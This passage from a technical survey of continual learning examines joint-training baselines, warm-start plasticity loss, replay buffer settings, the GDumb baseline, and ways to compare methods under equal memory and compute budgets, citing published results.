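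| I-JEPA | 54.79 | 56.59 | 60.21 | 59.82 | 62.64 |

They conclude that storing about 15% of the data matches the ensemble, and that storing about 30% closes half the remaining gap to incremental joint training. The table supports the 15% figure for labels and Barlow Twins, but with I-JEPA that buffer ended 3.2 points below the ensemble. The largest buffer closed 60% of the remaining gap with Barlow Twins, but only 33% with labels and 14% with I-JEPA, so "half" overstates the result for two of the three.

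The percentages match the size of the final buffer as a share of the whole dataset, including the last chunk, which needs no storage. The two larger buffers held about 20% and 40% of each earlier chunk.

Penalties on outputs gave results close to the ensemble's. Learning without Forgetting reached 79.93% with labels, 0.6 points below the ensemble. CaSSLe, a similar method for learning without labels, reached 72.07% with Barlow Twins, 0.8 points above the corresponding ensemble. Hess and colleagues take this as evidence that such penalties prevent forgetting but don't supply co-observation. But CaSSLe's small lead suggests that the ensemble is only an approximate limit for a method that trains on one chunk at a time.

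The researchers state two limits besides the fixed training schedule. The compressed ensemble is only a proxy for a single network that forgets nothing, and all the experiments used image datasets of moderate size, so the effect could be larger or smaller in models with billions of weights. They don't claim that co-observation usually matters as much as forgetting. They expect forgetting to dominate when a method starts from a pretrained model and changes it only slightly.

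### Loss of plasticity and warm starts

A warm start, which means continuing from previously trained weights instead of random ones, can lower a network's final accuracy even when the new dataset contains all of the old one. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an 18-layer network on a random half of the data until it stopped improving, then on all of it. With the Adam optimiser, this network reached 74.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.0% for a freshly initialised one. On CIFAR-100 the scores were 35.0% and 41.4%. On SVHN, an easier dataset, they were almost equal.

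The warm-started network fitted its training images as well as the fresh one but did worse on unseen images. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) therefore divides plasticity into trainability, the ability to keep reducing the training loss, and generalisability, the ability to do well on new data. Many remedies for lost plasticity target only trainability, so a method can keep reducing its training loss and still end below the oracle.

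Ash and Adams found a possible cause in the gradients. After the first phase, the network classifies the old half almost perfectly, so those images produce very small gradients while the new half produces large ones. Training in the second phase therefore differs from training on a balanced mixture. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) adds that random starting weights are designed to be easy to overwrite, while a warm-started network has to overwrite features it has already learned. *FIRE* (2026) lists other causes from the literature, including small or mislabelled early datasets.

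Ash and Adams tried every combination of four batch sizes and three learning rates in both phases, but this did not fix the warm start. Some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights, so the second phase of training had in effect discarded the first. Even a few epochs on half the data caused damage. Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, lost at most 0.9 points.

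The remedy they proposed, shrink and perturb, changes the weights once before each new phase:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{old}}+\text{small random noise},\qquad 0<\alpha<1$$

Shrinking the weights mostly preserves which class has the highest score but makes the network less confident. If two classes have scores of 10 and 0, the softmax gives the leading class a probability of 99.995%. Scores of 1 and 0 give the same class 73%. Old images then produce larger gradients again, closer in size to those of the new images.

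Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, compared continued training with training from scratch on CIFAR-100, with 70 old classes, 30 new ones and full access to the old data. Continuing directly from the old weights was slower and less accurate than starting from scratch. With shrink and perturb ($\alpha = 0.4$), the continued network learned faster than the fresh one and reached higher final accuracy. They then added a penalty on moving away from the original random weights, sampled the easiest and hardest old images less often, and shortened the learning-rate schedule. With all these changes, the continued network matched the fresh network's accuracy with 2.7 times less computation, not counting the computation used to train the old model.

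Training in stages can therefore outperform training from scratch. Hess and colleagues measured plasticity losses with ordinary warm starts, and a better restart might reduce or reverse them. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that networks kept their plasticity longer on four benchmarks when tasks changed gradually, so benchmarks with sudden task switches may exaggerate the problem. Sudden switches can't be the only cause, because Ash and Adams found the damage with two random halves of one dataset.

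### Conflicting tasks

Joint training can also score lower than sequential training because the tasks interfere with each other. *Is Multi-Task Learning an Upper Bound for Continual Learning?* (Wu, Tran and colleagues, 2022) uses five tasks built from the same unlabelled images. Each task trained a network to produce similar features for two altered copies of an image, and only the type of alteration differed between tasks. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the alterations were cropping, flipping, colour changes, added noise and conversion to grey. The sequential runs used CaSSLe with 100 epochs per task, and the joint run had 500 epochs. A linear probe then measured how well the features identified the objects in the images.

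On CIFAR-10 the joint run reached 50.55%, while the sequential runs reached between 52.24% and 60.90%, depending on the order of the tasks. On CIFAR-100 the joint run reached 25.76% and the sequential runs 26.47% to 33.77%. On MNIST all scores were about 99%.

Most of the harm to joint training on CIFAR-10 seems to come from one task, converting images to grey. Joint training on the other four tasks reached 59.57%, and adding the grey task cut this by nine points. When a sequential run learned the same four tasks and then grey, its accuracy fell only from 57.83% to 57.38%. A network that learns to treat a colour image and its grey copy alike probably discards colour, even though colour helps to identify objects. In the sequential run, the penalty on forgetting protected the earlier features from this change.

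The oracle lost here because joint training minimises the average loss over the five tasks, but the probe measured object recognition, which none of the tasks trained directly. The size of the effect is less certain. Wu and colleagues used one fixed learning rate for every run, and all the features were weak, since cropping alone reached 53.60%.

Tasks can also conflict because the environment changes permanently. Lanzillota and colleagues compare the joint network with one that resets its weights at every task. The reset network has extra error early in each task, while it learns from scratch. The joint network can have extra error throughout the task, because fitting old tasks keeps it away from the best solution for the current one. The early error adds less to the average the longer the task lasts, so beyond a critical duration the reset network has the lower average error. For example,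 if learning from scratch adds 500 to the error summed over all updates, and the joint network settles at an error 0.05 higher than the reset network, the two break even after 10,000 updates.

Lanzillota and colleagues also tested a method that trains on a window of recent tasks, and it beat both extremes when the data drifted in a controlled way. They measured error on the current task during learning, so these results don't show that a reset network would beat the oracle on final average accuracy, which also counts the old tasks.

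### Too few examples of the new classes

In few-shot class-incremental learning, the model first learns many classes from plenty of data, then learns new classes from only a few examples each. *A New Benchmark for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) used 60 base classes of CIFAR-100, with 500 training images each, and 40 new classes with five images each. The new classes make up less than 1% of the training images but 40% of the final test.

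Ordinary joint training weights every image equally, so the new classes, with only a few images each, have almost no influence on the model. The table shows accuracy after the last stage. SAVC, LIMIT and YourSelf all beat ordinary joint training, and SAVC was the most accurate of the eight few-shot methods in the study.

| Run | All classes | Base classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 48.1 | 78.8 | 1.9 |
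| SAVC | 54.7 | 76.5 | 22.2 |
| Joint training corrected for imbalance | 55.3 | 70.5 | 32.5 |

The corrected run blends images of common and rare classes, reweights the loss and changes the optimiser to favour rare classes. Kim and colleagues chose these three techniques from eight by random search. With them, the oracle ranks first again, but by only 0.6 points, and SAVC has twice as many weights. The imbalance is smaller on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs with 30 training images per class. Ordinary joint training scored 40.1% on the new classes there, and only SAVC beat it overall, by 59.9% to 58.3%.

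The ordinary oracle was trained on all the data, but it wasn't a suitable reference because it minimised the error per image while the test weighted all classes equally. If the compared methods correct for rare classes, the oracle needs a correction too.

### Updating a model that is already good

In ContinualDrive, a benchmark for driving planners, joint training beat sequential training but did not beat the model it started from. The table shows closed-loop scores on the 56 main scenarios from Li, Mao and colleagues.

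| Planner and training | Deployed model | Sequential | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, all weights | 0.528 | 0.258 | 0.480 |
| Diffusion Planner, adapters only | 0.823 | 0.318 | 0.822 |

Joint training recovered 82% of PlanTF's lost performance and almost all of Diffusion Planner's. Training on one group at a time therefore caused most of the damage, but it doesn't explain why the new data brought no improvement. Part of the reason may be that the models were trained to copy recorded drivers. Two joint runs of PlanTF copied them more closely than the deployed model did, with errors of 3.23 and 2.95 metres against 3.56, but both drove worse in closed loop.

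Matching PlanTF's oracle would leave the car with a worse planner than the one already deployed. The sequential and joint scores alone don't show this, so a study that updates an existing model needs that model as a third reference. Diffusion Planner with replay scored 0.828, slightly above both the joint run and the deployed model, but the panel could detect only differences of about 0.07 or more. On the larger set of 630 scenarios, the replay model scored 0.820, below the deployed model's 0.851.

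### Matching joint accuracy with a frozen pretrained model

A method can also beat one joint-training run and lose to another. In one task order, the phone-app agent of Yao and colleagues scored slightly higher than joint reinforcement learning but not higher than joint imitation learning.

The choice of oracle matters most for the strongest claim to have reached one. *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (Momeni and Liu, 2025) reports that class-incremental learning can now reach the accuracy of joint training and is ready for practical use. Its evidence is KLDA, a method introduced in *Continual Learning Using a Kernel-Based Method Over Foundation Models* (Momeni, Mazumder and Liu, 2024).

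KLDA extracts features from each text or image with a frozen pretrained network, then expands them to 5,000 features with a fixed set of random cosine functions, which makes the classes easier to separate with linear boundaries. It stores the mean of the expanded features for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. These define a Gaussian for each class, and KLDA assigns a new example to the class whose Gaussian fits it best. KLDA trains no weights, so it avoids the forgetting that weight updates cause.

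The oracle was the same pretrained network, fine-tuned jointly on all the new classes with every weight trainable. The researchers trained it for 50 epochs and tried several learning rates, batch sizes and lengths. The text datasets below contain user requests sorted by intent, except DBpedia, which contains Wikipedia articles. The text results use the language model BART-base, and the image results use DINOv2-base, which was pretrained on unlabeled images.

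| Dataset | KLDA | Five KLDA models combined | Joint fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC (text) | 95.90 | 96.62 | 95.33 |
| Banking (text) | 92.23 | 93.03 | 91.36 |
| DBpedia (text) | 94.13 | 94.53 | 94.83 |
| HWU (text) | 87.27 | 89.78 | 88.60 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 88.81 | Not reported | 90.30 |
| Tiny ImageNet (images) | 83.18 | Not reported | 86.43 |

On text, a single KLDA model beat the oracle on two datasets and scored below it on two. Combining five KLDA models beat the oracle on three, but the oracle was a single network, and combining several fine-tuned networks would probably have raised its score too. The five KLDA models together store about 147 million extra values, more than the 139.5 million weights of BART-base. On images, KLDA equalled the oracle on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of car models but scored below it on the two datasets in the table.

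KLDA's averages and shared matrix don't depend on the order in which examples arrive. Running it on all the classes at once would produce the same classifier, so it has no gap to its own joint version. The comparison with fine-tuning is therefore between two ways of using a pretrained network on about 10,000 training texts. It shows that frozen features are good enough for these text datasets, but not that a network can learn new features in stages as well as it would jointly. Hess and colleagues found the co-observation gap in networks that learn features in stages. They expect methods with frozen features to avoid that gap, because such methods learn no new features.

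Momeni and colleagues acknowledge that KLDA may lose accuracy if the pretrained features don't suit the subject. They suggest adapting the network to a large amount of text on that subject before continual learning begins. They attribute the shortfall on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet to image features that are still not rich enough. Joint fine-tuning can improve those features during training, while KLDA uses them unchanged.

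## Replay settings and a common memory budget

A larger replay buffer closes more of the gap to the joint-training oracle, partly because the network sees more old and new examples side by side. Most papers state the buffer size, but replay has at least six other settings, so two papers that both test "replay with 2,000 exemplars" may use quite different procedures. Exemplars also take up storage, which regularisation and architectural methods use for weights instead. A fair comparison of the three kinds of method therefore needs to report all the replay settings and measure every method's storage in the same unit.

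### The settings of a replay method

Plain replay adds stored examples to each batch of new ones. It also stores some of the new examples, either at every step or at the end of the task. Each part can be done in more than one way.

| Setting | Common choices |
|---|---|
| Buffer size | A fixed total, or a fixed number of examples per class or task |
| What enters the buffer | A random sample of everything seen, the latest examples of each class, or examples close to the class average |
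| What the program stores with each example | The correct label, the network's outputs, or both |
| Which stored examples a batch uses | Random ones, or those that the next update would harm most (MIR) |
| Share of old data in a batch | In proportion to the amount of data, or a fixed share such as half |
| Weight of the loss on old data | 1, a tuned constant, or a value that changes during training |
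| Augmentation | None, crops and flips, or blends of several images |

A buffer with a fixed total size holds fewer exemplars per class as classes are added. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks of ten classes, a 2,000-exemplar buffer holds 200 per class after the first task and 20 after the last. A buffer that stores 20 exemplars per class also ends at 2,000, but it holds only 200 during the second task, a tenth as many as the fixed-size buffer.

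*Beyond Expert Replay* (2026), a paper on robot control, stores 100 frames per old task, so its buffer grows to 900 frames by the tenth task. *Reliability-Aware and Anatomy-Preserving Replay for Continual Echocardiographic Segmentation* (Ullah, Choi and Kim, 2026) combines the two designs by capping its buffer at 1,800 heart ultrasound images and protecting part of it for each earlier dataset, so a large or recent dataset can't crowd out the older ones.

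Buffer sizes also vary between methods. When Li and colleagues reproduced published CIFAR-100 results in LibContinual, they kept the original papers' buffer sizes, which were 2,000 images for iCaRL and 10,000 for ER-ACE. The larger buffer holds a fifth of the training set.

### What enters the buffer

Reservoir sampling fills the buffer's $M$ places with the first $M$ examples. After that, the $n$-th example enters with probability $M/n$ and replaces a randomly chosen stored example. Every example seen so far then has the same chance, $M/n$, of being in the buffer. Reservoir sampling doesn't require knowing where one task ends and the next begins (*SLE-FNO*, 2026).

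Reservoir sampling leaves the number of exemplars per class to chance. With 100 places for 100 equally common classes, the probability that a given class has no exemplar is about 37%. With 1,300 places, it is about two in a million. A ring buffer avoids this problem by reserving places for each class and filling them with that class's latest examples. Reservoir sampling also copies any imbalance in the data, so a class that makes up 1% of the stream gets about 1% of the places.

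Herding, which iCaRL uses, selects examples one at a time so that the average of their features stays as close as possible to the class average. It needs all the examples of a class at once, so it can't be used when data arrives in a single pass.

Bagus and Gepperth found that the choice of exemplars matters more when the buffer is smaller, and that some very simple selection rules of their own outperformed more elaborate published methods.

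A method can also choose which stored examples to replay. Yang, Feng and Chan (2022), in *A Benchmark and Empirical Analysis for Replay Strategies in Continual Learning*, drew a random subset of the buffer at each step and compared eight rules for choosing examples from it. On MNIST, nearly all the rules reached about 87% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy ranged from 33.9% to 40.9%, with MIR best. On MiniImageNet, it ranged from 10.7% to 15.8%, with a rule based on the network's uncertainty about its own weights best. The uncertainty rule led to clearly more forgetting than the others on a fourth dataset, which had 121 classes per task. Running times differed more than accuracies. On CIFAR-10, the slowest rule took 283 seconds per run and the fastest alternative to random choice took 89.

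### The share of old data in each batch

Suppose a task brings 5,000 new images and the buffer stores 2,000 old ones, as in the tenth task of CIFAR-100. Pooled sampling draws batches from all 7,000 images, so about 29% of each batch is stored data. Half-and-half sampling puts 64 new and 64 stored images in each batch of 128. One pass through the 5,000 new images also draws 5,000 stored ones, so each stored image appears 2.5 times on average. The table adds joint training on all 50,000 images for comparison.

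| | Pooled | Half-and-half | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old images in a batch of 128 | 37 | 64 | 115 |
| Updates per pass over the new images | 55 | 79 | 391 |
| Appearances of each available old image per pass | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Share of the batch from the current task | 71% | 50% | 10% |
| Share from each of the nine earlier tasks | 3.2% | 5.6% | 10% |

Half-and-half sampling gives old tasks more influence, but it repeats the small set of stored images more often. With 20 passes per task, each stored image appears 50 times during one task, so the network can start to memorise them. Half-and-half sampling also makes 44% more updates than pooled sampling for the same number of passes over the new data, so some of its advantage could come from longer training.

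*Beyond Expert Replay* fills half of every batch with replayed frames, so each frame is repeated less often as the buffer grows. The buffer holds 100 frames during the second task and 900 during the tenth. If the tasks are equally long, each frame from the first task appears nine times as often during task two as during task ten.

*Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* (2025) tests two ways of using a buffer with 1% of each earlier task. One mixes stored examples into the batches throughout training. The other trains on the new task alone, then adds a separate replay phase at the end. With the second method, the model can forget earlier tasks before replay restores its performance on them, and tests at task ends can't detect that temporary loss.

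*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* (2025) expresses pooled replay as a plain average over $M$ stored and $n$ new examples:

$$L=\frac{1}{M+n}\Big(\sum_{\text{stored}}\ell+\sum_{\text{new}}\ell\Big)$$

It describes this average as an unbiased estimate of the loss over all tasks. That is true for randomly chosen exemplars only if the buffer is as large as all the earlier data combined. In the example above, the old tasks should get 90% of the weight but get only 29%. Pooled replay therefore favours the current task, and the bias grows with every task when the buffer's total size is fixed.

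The program can correct the bias through the weight of the loss on old data. Li and colleagues write the combined loss as

$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\beta\,L_{\text{buffer}}$$

where each term is an average over its own examples. Pooled sampling in the example corresponds to $\beta=0.4$, half-and-half sampling to $\beta=1$, and joint training on ten equal tasks to $\beta=9$. A published value of $\beta$ therefore means little unless the paper also states what the batches contain. Nor can a large $\beta$ turn a small buffer into the full dataset, because it only multiplies the influence of the same few images.

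Ullah and colleagues adjust the replay weight during training. They check accuracy on earlier datasets at intervals and increase the weight when accuracy falls. The checks need labelled validation images from the earlier datasets, and a strict storage limit would have to count these images too.

### Augmentation and stored outputs

The oracle and every replay method in a comparison need the same augmentation, which is likely to help most when a small buffer repeats its images often.

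A replay method can also store the network's outputs with each image. Dark experience replay, by Buzzega and colleagues, trains the network to reproduce its earlier scores for every class, and their variant DER++ also uses the correct label. The scores contain more information than the label, such as which wrong classes the network scored highly, but they take up more space. For 100 classes, the scores need 400 bytes at four bytes each, while a label needs one byte. The extra space is 13% of the 3,072 bytes of a CIFAR image. With 1,000 classes, the scores would need 4,000 bytes, more than the image.

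### GDumb: training on the buffer alone

A replay method may score well because its network learned from the whole stream or mainly from the stored images. *GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) separates the two by training only on stored examples. It sets a quota for each class by dividing the buffer's capacity by the number of classes seen so far, and it stores a new example if its class is new or below the quota. If the buffer is full, it makes room by removing a random example from the largest class. To make predictions, it trains a new network from scratch on the buffer.

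Prabhu and colleagues used the same training settings throughout, without tuning. For each comparison, the table gives the accuracy of GDumb and of the best other method. In the single-pass tests, the other methods could use each new image only once but could reuse stored images.

| Benchmark | Task label given | Passes over new data | Stored images | GDumb | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
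| MNIST | No | One | 500 | 91.9 | 87.6 (MIR) |
| CIFAR-10 | No | One | 200 | 35.0 | 29.8 (MIR) |
| CIFAR-10 | No | One | 1,000 | 61.3 | 49.3 (MIR, five updates per batch) |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | One | 1,105 | 60.3 | 68.5 (plain replay) |
| SVHN | No | Many | 4,400 | 93.4 | 94.0 (iTAML) |
| CIFAR-100, average over stages | No | Many | 2,000 | 45.2 | 63.8 (BiC) |
| Tiny ImageNet | Yes | Many | 4,500 | 45.5 | 56.0 (PackNet) |
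| Tiny ImageNet | Yes | Many | 9,000 | 57.3 | 56.0 (PackNet) |

In the CIFAR-10 test with 1,000 exemplars, GDumb trained on 2% of the data and beat methods trained on all of it. A replay method that loses to GDumb with the same buffer has either learned little from the other 98% or forgotten what it learned. Prabhu and colleagues concluded that researchers needed to question the field's progress, and they proposed GDumb as a baseline for every new method.

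The CIFAR-100 results were the opposite. With 2,000 exemplars and many passes over each task, GDumb ended at 24.1% accuracy, while iCaRL reached 42.9% and BiC, which corrects the last layer's preference for new classes, reached 46.9%. Training on the 48,000 images that GDumb ignored therefore gained these methods about 20 points. GDumb also scored lower than plain replay on CIFAR-100 with task labels, where the network only needs to tell five classes apart and learns more from a single pass.

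Buffer size can reverse the ranking of methods. On Tiny ImageNet, doubling the buffer from 4,500 to 9,000 images raised GDumb's score by 11.8 points but iCaRL's by only 1.4. GDumb went from three points behind iCaRL to seven ahead, and it also passed PackNet, which stores no images.

GDumb differs from the other methods in several ways, so we can't tell from its wins which difference held the others back. It trains a fresh network for a long time on a class-balanced buffer. Except on MNIST, it also uses CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels in the same proportion. Too few updates can't explain the whole gap, because making five updates per batch raised plain replay's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 41.3% to 42.4%. In the Tiny ImageNet comparison, GDumb also used a different type of network, and the other methods used dropout, weight decay or neither in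 place of CutMix.

Another test started from a network trained on 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and added one class at a time. Averaged over the stages, GDumb scored 58.4%, against 44.2% for iCaRL and 47.1% for BiC. GDumb's score is surprisingly high for training on 20 images per class, because the same amount of data gave it only 24.1% at the end of the earlier test. The network trained on the first 50 classes probably contributed much of the score.

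GDumb's result on MNIST shows that a network trained for long enough on 500 balanced digits reaches 90% or more. The buffer-only run of Bagus and Gepperth reached 35.5%, so it probably had too few updates.

*Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) compares a new recognition method with several replay methods on images that arrive in blocks of five. When DER++ replayed 80 stored images with each block, it was the only replay method to beat the new method's accuracy while forgetting as little. The researchers argue that this no longer counts as continual learning, because 94% of each update came from stored data.

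But a high share of old data isn't a fault in itself, since old data also makes up 90% of the training set in joint training on ten equal tasks. The number of stored images is a better criterion, and here the buffer was 80% as large as the whole training set of one class. Training a new network on the 80 images alone would test the objection directly. GDumb has not always been a strong baseline in later work. Plain replay beat it by 43 points in Bhatt and colleagues' 2024 class-incremental audio test.

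### Images and weights in bytes

GDumb makes replay methods comparable with each other, but a comparison with regularisation and architectural methods also has to count stored weights. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Model or 603 Exemplars*, convert weights into images. ResNet-32, a small network common in CIFAR experiments, has 463,504 weights of four bytes each. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values of one byte each, or 3,072 bytes:

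$$\frac{463{,}504\times 4}{3{,}072}\approx 603$$

One copy of the network therefore takes up as much space as 603 images. The table shows the memory each method needs during training on ten tasks, calculated the same way and not counting the network.

| Method | What it keeps | Megabytes | CIFAR images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PackNet | One bit per weight for each task | 0.6 | 189 |
| Learning without Forgetting | A copy of the old network | 1.9 | 603 |
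| EWC | Old weights and importance values | 3.7 | 1,207 |
| Plain replay | 2,000 images | 6.1 | 2,000 |
| iCaRL | 2,000 images and a copy of the old network | 8.0 | 2,603 |
| Separate network for each task | Nine more networks | 16.7 | 5,431 |

EWC stores no images, but the memory its penalty uses could hold about 1,200 CIFAR-100 images, or 12 per class. If EWC keeps a separate penalty for each of nine earlier tasks instead of merging them, that memory could hold about 10,900 images. On MNIST, Hsu and colleagues gave replay as much memory as the weight penalties used, and replay scored about 70 points higher in class-incremental learning.

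The figures depend on when the researchers measure memory. Between tasks, the old network is the same as the current one, so Learning without Forgetting needs no extra space until training resumes. The version of EWC that merges its penalties around the latest weights also needs only its importance values during this time, which take the space of 603 images. Replay has to keep its images all the time. Regularisation therefore compares better with replay under a budget for permanent storage than under a budget for memory during training.

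The number of images that take up as much memory as one network also depends on numerical precision and image compression. Storing each weight in two bytes instead of four halves the network's size. Zhou and colleagues count ImageNet photographs uncompressed, at 150,528 bytes each, so one ResNet-18 takes up as much memory as 297 images. JPEG files of the same photographs would be several times smaller, so a real device could keep many more of them in the same space.

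An equal-memory rule stops being useful for large networks. ViT-B/16, a pretrained network common in recent papers, has about 86 million weights, which take up 344 MB. EWC would need another 688 MB to store two extra values per weight, while the whole CIFAR-100 training set takes up only 154 MB. Replay with the same memory as EWC could therefore keep every image, which would make it joint training.

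### Equal memory for stored images and stored networks

Zhou and colleagues used the conversion to re-examine class-incremental methods that add a whole network for every task. The best-known is dynamically expandable representation, also abbreviated DER but unrelated to dark experience replay. It freezes the old networks, trains a new one on the current task and the exemplars, and classifies images using the combined features of all the networks. Earlier comparisons had given DER and the replay methods the same number of exemplars but ignored the memory used by the extra networks. When the researchers gave iCaRL enough extra exemplars to match DER's total memory, its average accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 62% to 70%.

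The table shows final accuracy when all methods have equal memory. MEMO, the paper's own method, shares the early layers between tasks, adds only a new final block for each task, and uses the saved memory for exemplars. DER has 2,000 exemplars in every row.

| Benchmark | Total memory | Exemplars for replay and iCaRL | Plain replay | iCaRL | DER | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 41.2 MB | 13,466 | 58.8 | 59.2 | 57.3 | 62.6 |
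| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 23.5 MB | 7,431 | 55.6 | 58.5 | 60.3 | 62.0 |
| ImageNet-100, 50 classes, then 10 tasks of 5 | 756 MB | 4,970 | 51.3 | 57.3 | 70.3 | 71.5 |

On CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks, plain replay beats DER by 1.4 points because it can store 11,466 more exemplars, or 23% of the training set, in the memory DER uses for 19 extra networks. With ten tasks, DER leads by 4.7 points, and on ImageNet-100 it leads by 19. An extra network takes as much memory as 1.2% of the training images on CIFAR-100, but only about 0.2% on ImageNet-100. Replacing a network with exemplars on ImageNet-100 therefore adds too few images to matter, which probably explains much of DER's lead there.

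Zhou and colleagues also varied the total memory on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks. At 7.6 MB, DER had room for only ten very small networks, and it performed worse than the replay methods, which had one ResNet-32 and 2,000 exemplars. By 12.4 MB, DER had overtaken them. A comparison at a single budget would have missed this change in ranking.

One proposal is to rank methods by the area under the curve of accuracy against memory. iCaRL scores higher than DER when the curve uses average incremental accuracy (10.81 to 10.74) but lower when it uses final accuracy (8.64 to 8.95), so the ranking still depends on the choice of accuracy measure.

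Zhou and colleagues don't count the frozen copy of the old network that iCaRL uses in training. They give iCaRL as many exemplars as plain replay, which needs no copy. Counting the copy would leave iCaRL with 603 fewer exemplars on CIFAR-100. That is about 8% of its exemplars when it has 7,431, but 30% at the smallest budget, when it has 2,000.

### LibContinual's unified memory budget

In LibContinual, Li and colleagues extend the idea to pretrained models. They sort stored information into images, features, copies of the model, added weights and prompts (short learned inputs that steer a frozen network), and measure all of it in megabytes. They test the methods at different memory budgets on four datasets.

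On CIFAR-10, iCaRL's final accuracy rose from about 35% at 4 MB to 91.44% at 100 MB. WA, a replay method that rescales the last layer's weights for new classes, reached 82.28% with nearly the same memory. EWC and Learning without Forgetting used little memory and stayed among the weakest methods.

The number of images behind each figure depends on what else the budget has to cover. The main text defines the budget as all memory beyond the weights of the backbone, the network that every method trains or uses. But the worked example for iCaRL includes 6.14 MB for 2,000 images, 1.89 MB for the old copy of the network and another 1.89 MB for the network in training, 9.93 MB altogether. At 3,072 bytes per image, the possible readings give these buffers:

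| What the budget covers | Images at 4 MB | Images at 100 MB | Share of the training set at 100 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 1,302 | 32,552 | 65% |
| Images and the old copy | 686 | 31,936 | 64% |
| Images, the old copy and the network in training | 70 | 31,320 | 63% |

At 100 MB, iCaRL stores nearly two thirds of CIFAR-10 under any of the readings, and 154 MB would hold all of it. Its accuracy of over 90% therefore reflects training on most of the data more than learning without it. At 4 MB, the buffer holds from 7 to 130 images per class, depending on the reading.

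Li and colleagues suggest judging progress by accuracy per megabyte, but this ratio favors small budgets too much. iCaRL scores about 9 points per megabyte at the low end of the memory range and 0.9 at the high end. A program that guesses at random among ten classes, with 10% accuracy and 0.1 MB of memory, would score 100. Plotting accuracy against memory, or reporting accuracy at a few fixed budgets, avoids the problem.

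### Leaving the backbone out

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MIITA*, set a common memory budget for small language models. It covers replay examples, text summaries, prompts, adapters and stored statistics, but not the backbone. They exclude the backbone because its size differs widely between methods, so a comparison of total memory would mostly reflect which method used the larger network. The exclusion is harmless when all methods share one backbone, because it then subtracts the same amount from each.

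When the backbones differ, excluding them from the memory count leaves out most of the memory used. In LibContinual, RanPAC reached 90.59% on CIFAR-100 with 16 MB of extra memory, which seems far less than replay with a large buffer needs. But its frozen ViT-B/16 brings the total to about 360 MB. A ResNet-32, an old copy of it and the whole CIFAR-100 training set would fit in less than half of that. The large network may still be the better use of the memory, but a phone or a robot has to store the backbone too.

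The worked examples in the appendix also count memory differently for the two groups. The totals for iCaRL and GPM include the network they train. GPM, which blocks weight updates along the directions old tasks use, needs 50.2 MB, of which the network takes up 26.8 MB. L2P learns prompts for a frozen pretrained network, and its total of 0.49 MB covers only the prompts and classifier.

The main text lists L2P at more than 440 MB on every dataset and uses it as the main example of memory that brings little benefit, since CodaPrompt did better with 15.7 MB. The other figure for L2P is about 900 times smaller and would place it among the methods that use the least memory in the comparison.

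Researchers can avoid these problems by reporting the memory for the backbone and the extra memory separately. Readers who already have the model on their device can then use the extra-memory figure, and those who don't can add the two. Methods that grow with every task also need a figure for the end of the sequence, and another for test time if they use less memory then. EWC, for example, can delete its importance values after training, while DER needs all its networks for every prediction.

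### When rules forbid storage

A common memory budget treats a megabyte of images and a megabyte of weights as interchangeable, but Li and colleagues note that privacy regulations often prohibit keeping raw user data for long. Under such rules, a replay method can't retain even one raw user exemplar long term, whatever its budget.

The CIFAR-100 test of Prabhu and colleagues shows roughly how much accuracy methods lose when they can't store images. Without stored images, EWC ended at 9.5% and Learning without Forgetting at 14.1%. The best method without a buffer, deep model consolidation, reached 23.8%. It trains a separate network on the new classes and merges it with the old one, using unlabelled images from another source. With 2,000 stored images, which take up about 6 MB, BiC reached 46.9%, 23 points more than deep model consolidation.

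Ullah and colleagues keep real patient ultrasound images in their buffer and acknowledge that this creates storage and data-governance requirements. Replaying generated images could reduce these requirements, but errors in those images may pass into the trained model. Storing features instead may expose less of the raw data, but the features go out of date as the network changes, and compression can remove the fine spatial detail needed to outline a heart chamber. Data-governance rules may also cover features and generators if someone could use them to reconstruct a patient's image.

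Benchmarks on public images can't show whether a hospital or company is allowed to store past examples. A paper can make its results useful in either case by reporting two rankings, one of all methods at equal memory and one of only the methods that store no examples.

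## Compute budgets

One method can train several times as much as another with the same memory budget. A two-point lead may come from extra weight updates, which use time and electricity just as a larger buffer uses storage. A fair comparison therefore also caps training, measured in a unit that covers everything a method does with its data.

### Counting passes

The forward pass, in which the network calculates its outputs for a batch of examples, is a convenient unit of compute. The backward pass, which calculates the gradients, takes about twice as much compute, so a plain weight update takes about as much as three forward passes. Distillation, which trains the network to match an older model's outputs, adds a forward pass through that model. Rules that choose which stored examples to replay add forward passes on candidates, including those they reject.

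In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) used these ratios to give fewer updates to methods that need more compute per update. The table compares the number of updates implied by the ratios with the number allowed in the study.

| Kind of update | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total cost in forward passes | Updates for the price of 100 plain ones | Updates the study allowed |
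|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 1 | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| Distillation | 2 | 1 | 4 | 75 | 67 |
| Costly selection, with three candidates for each example used | 4 | 1 | 6 | 50 | 50 |
| Last layer only | 1 | Almost none | 1 | 300 | 300 |

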